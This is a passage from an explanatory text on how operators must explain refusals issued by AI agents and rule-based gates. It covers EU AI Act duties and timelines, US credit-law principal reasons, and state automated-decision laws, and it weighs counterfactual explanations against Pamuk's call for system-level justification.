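A gate that only executes rules written by people may not count as an AI system, because the Act's introductory text excludes such software from the definition. But the city can't rely on this if a language model also assesses the application before the gate checks it, because a regulator would probably consider the model and the gate together.

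The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it. An operator that builds its own agent and gate may be both.

| Article | Main duty | What a counterfactual contributes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers build in automatic event logs | very little, though a good log allows someone to compute one later | the log itself |
| 13 | Providers give deployers what they need to interpret the output | examples of how the output depends on the facts | accuracy, limitations and known risks |
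| 14 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it | shows a reviewer which facts decided the case | the power to override or stop the system |
| 26 | Deployers assign competent overseers, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them | very little | trained staff, logs and notices |
| 86 | Deployers explain individual decisions on request | often covers the main elements of the decision | the AI system's role in the procedure |

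Article 86 is the closest of these to the GDPR's right to an explanation. It covers most Annex III systems and applies when a deployer uses a system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

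The person can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city's letter about the housing payment covers the main elements but not the AI system's role. It could add: "A language model read your application and proposed the payment. An automatic check then blocked it, and no member of staff reviewed the case."

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

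Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments didn't change it. Under the Act's general timetable, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant start date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city launches its agent in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the Act may not require the city to explain a refusal until 2030, though the GDPR can already require it to.

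### Principal reasons under US credit law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long entitled applicants to the specific principal reasons a lender refused them credit. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score, so the message "denied by policy" would be inadequate.

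The rule applies if a gate stops a lender's agent from approving a loan or raising a credit limit at the customer's request. It usually doesn't apply if the gate stops the agent from authorising one purchase on an existing card, or from issuing a refund, since a refund usually doesn't involve an application for credit.

A counterfactual and a statement of principal reasons can differ completely. Suppose a lender's passing score is 100 and an applicant gets 88. Compared with people who only just passed, she scored 10 points lower on repayment history and four points lower on income. Asking for $8,000 instead of $10,000 would have added 12 points, so the smallest change is to ask for less. A letter that tells her so is true and useful, but it omits repayment history and income, which are the principal reasons if the lender selects them by comparing her with people who only just passed. The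 official commentary on Regulation B suggests such a comparison as one acceptable method, and it doesn't allow a lender that uses a scoring system to leave out a principal reason.

Conversely, if the letter mentions only repayment history, and she improves hers to the level of people who just passed, her score rises to 98 and the lender refuses her again. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". A lender can meet the duty without giving her any usable advice, so it should send both the principal reasons and a tested counterfactual.

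The commentary also says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. This is sensible for a scoring system in which dozens of factors each contribute a few points, but it works less well for a gate where any one of several conditions is enough to block an action. If five conditions each rule out a loan, an applicant who learns of only four can fix them all and still be refused. The guidance isn't a legal maximum, so the lender can list the fifth.

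### State rules on automated decisions

Some states go further than federal credit law. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, comes closest to a right to a counterfactual. If a company has profiled someone's personal data for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, that person can ask why the profiling led to the decision and, if feasible, what they could have done to get a different one and what they could do in future. They can also review the data and, if the decision relied on inaccurate data, have it corrected and the decision reconsidered.

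"We would have approved you if you had applied before 1 September" may explain what would have changed a past decision, but nobody can act on it in October. To explain how to get a different decision in future, the company has to find a change that is still possible and check it against the rules that will apply when the person tries again. The law doesn't apply to government bodies, so it wouldn't cover a state benefits office.

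California's regulations on automated decision-making technology give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A person can ask what the business used the technology for, how the technology processed their information to produce an output, and how the business used that output. A counterfactual can illustrate how the technology processed the information, but it doesn't explain why the business used the technology or what it did with the output. The regulations also let a business withhold trade secrets and certain security information, whereas the CJEU requires an organisation to submit disputed secrets to an authority or court.

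Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have required a company to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how much the AI system contributed, and the data it used and their sources. The company would also have had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, and lawmakers have kept working on replacements, so an operator there should check which version applies.

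### Justifying the system as well as the decision

All these duties start from one person's case. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that focusing on individual cases isn't enough when governments use algorithms, and that counterfactual explanations can make matters worse.

Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but argues that it tells them what to do without showing whether the rule makes sense. They can follow the advice or ignore it, but they can't examine it, and when the stakes are high they have little real choice. In one of Pamuk's examples, an algorithm rates a child as high-risk, and the parents learn that they could keep the child if they stopped drinking or moved house. The advice helps them keep their family together but also gives the state more control over how they live.

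Counterfactuals also make a refusal look like the applicant's shortcoming. The housing letter tells the resident to reduce their savings and change their address, but it doesn't explain why the limit is €10,000 or why the city trusts the register more than a signed tenancy agreement.

Pamuk's strongest case is the algorithm that the UK government used to assign school-leavers' grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual could have shown such a student that they needed a higher rank within their school, but not that the design put students at those schools at a disadvantage. That became clear when the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. Protests followed, and the head of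 the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. The algorithm didn't use machine learning, so the case is also relevant to gates with written rules.

Pamuk calls this kind of account a system-level justification. Officials have to defend the system's purpose, how they set it up to achieve that purpose, and who gains or loses from it. Publishing technical details doesn't replace this defense. The developers of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were unusually open about their methods, but researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. According to Pamuk, county officials never publicly justified the trade-offs they had made.

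The defenders of counterfactuals whom Pamuk cites reply that people need to be able to plan their lives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argue that a setback does more damage when the person can't reverse it. A public debate about the savings limit might improve the policy next year, but the resident has rent to pay this month. The debate also won't reveal that the register has the wrong address for this person.

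Pamuk also worries that whoever selects the counterfactual controls the person's options, because current methods usually return only a few. This part of the objection is weaker for gates with written rules. She allows that the power need not be a problem if the explanations could be complete, and for a written policy of moderate size they can be, because an operator can compute every minimal repair and publish the rules alongside them. That removes much of the hidden choice about which options the person sees, but it doesn't justify the rules.

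Individual explanations can also help people demand that justification. Suppose the city computes the reasons for 1,000 blocked payments and finds that the address was the only reason in 300 of them. If 240 of those 300 applicants were living in temporary accommodation, the city has to defend a rule that mostly excludes people without a settled home, or change it. The city could find this pattern by adding up the reasons it gave each applicant, but nobody could have seen it from one letter.

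Pamuk's argument is about governments, which act in the public's name. A shop doesn't owe the public the same account of its refund limits, and a company owes even less for a rule about sending files to auditors. But within the company, the operator has good reason to ask why a rule exists when it blocks the same legitimate request every week.
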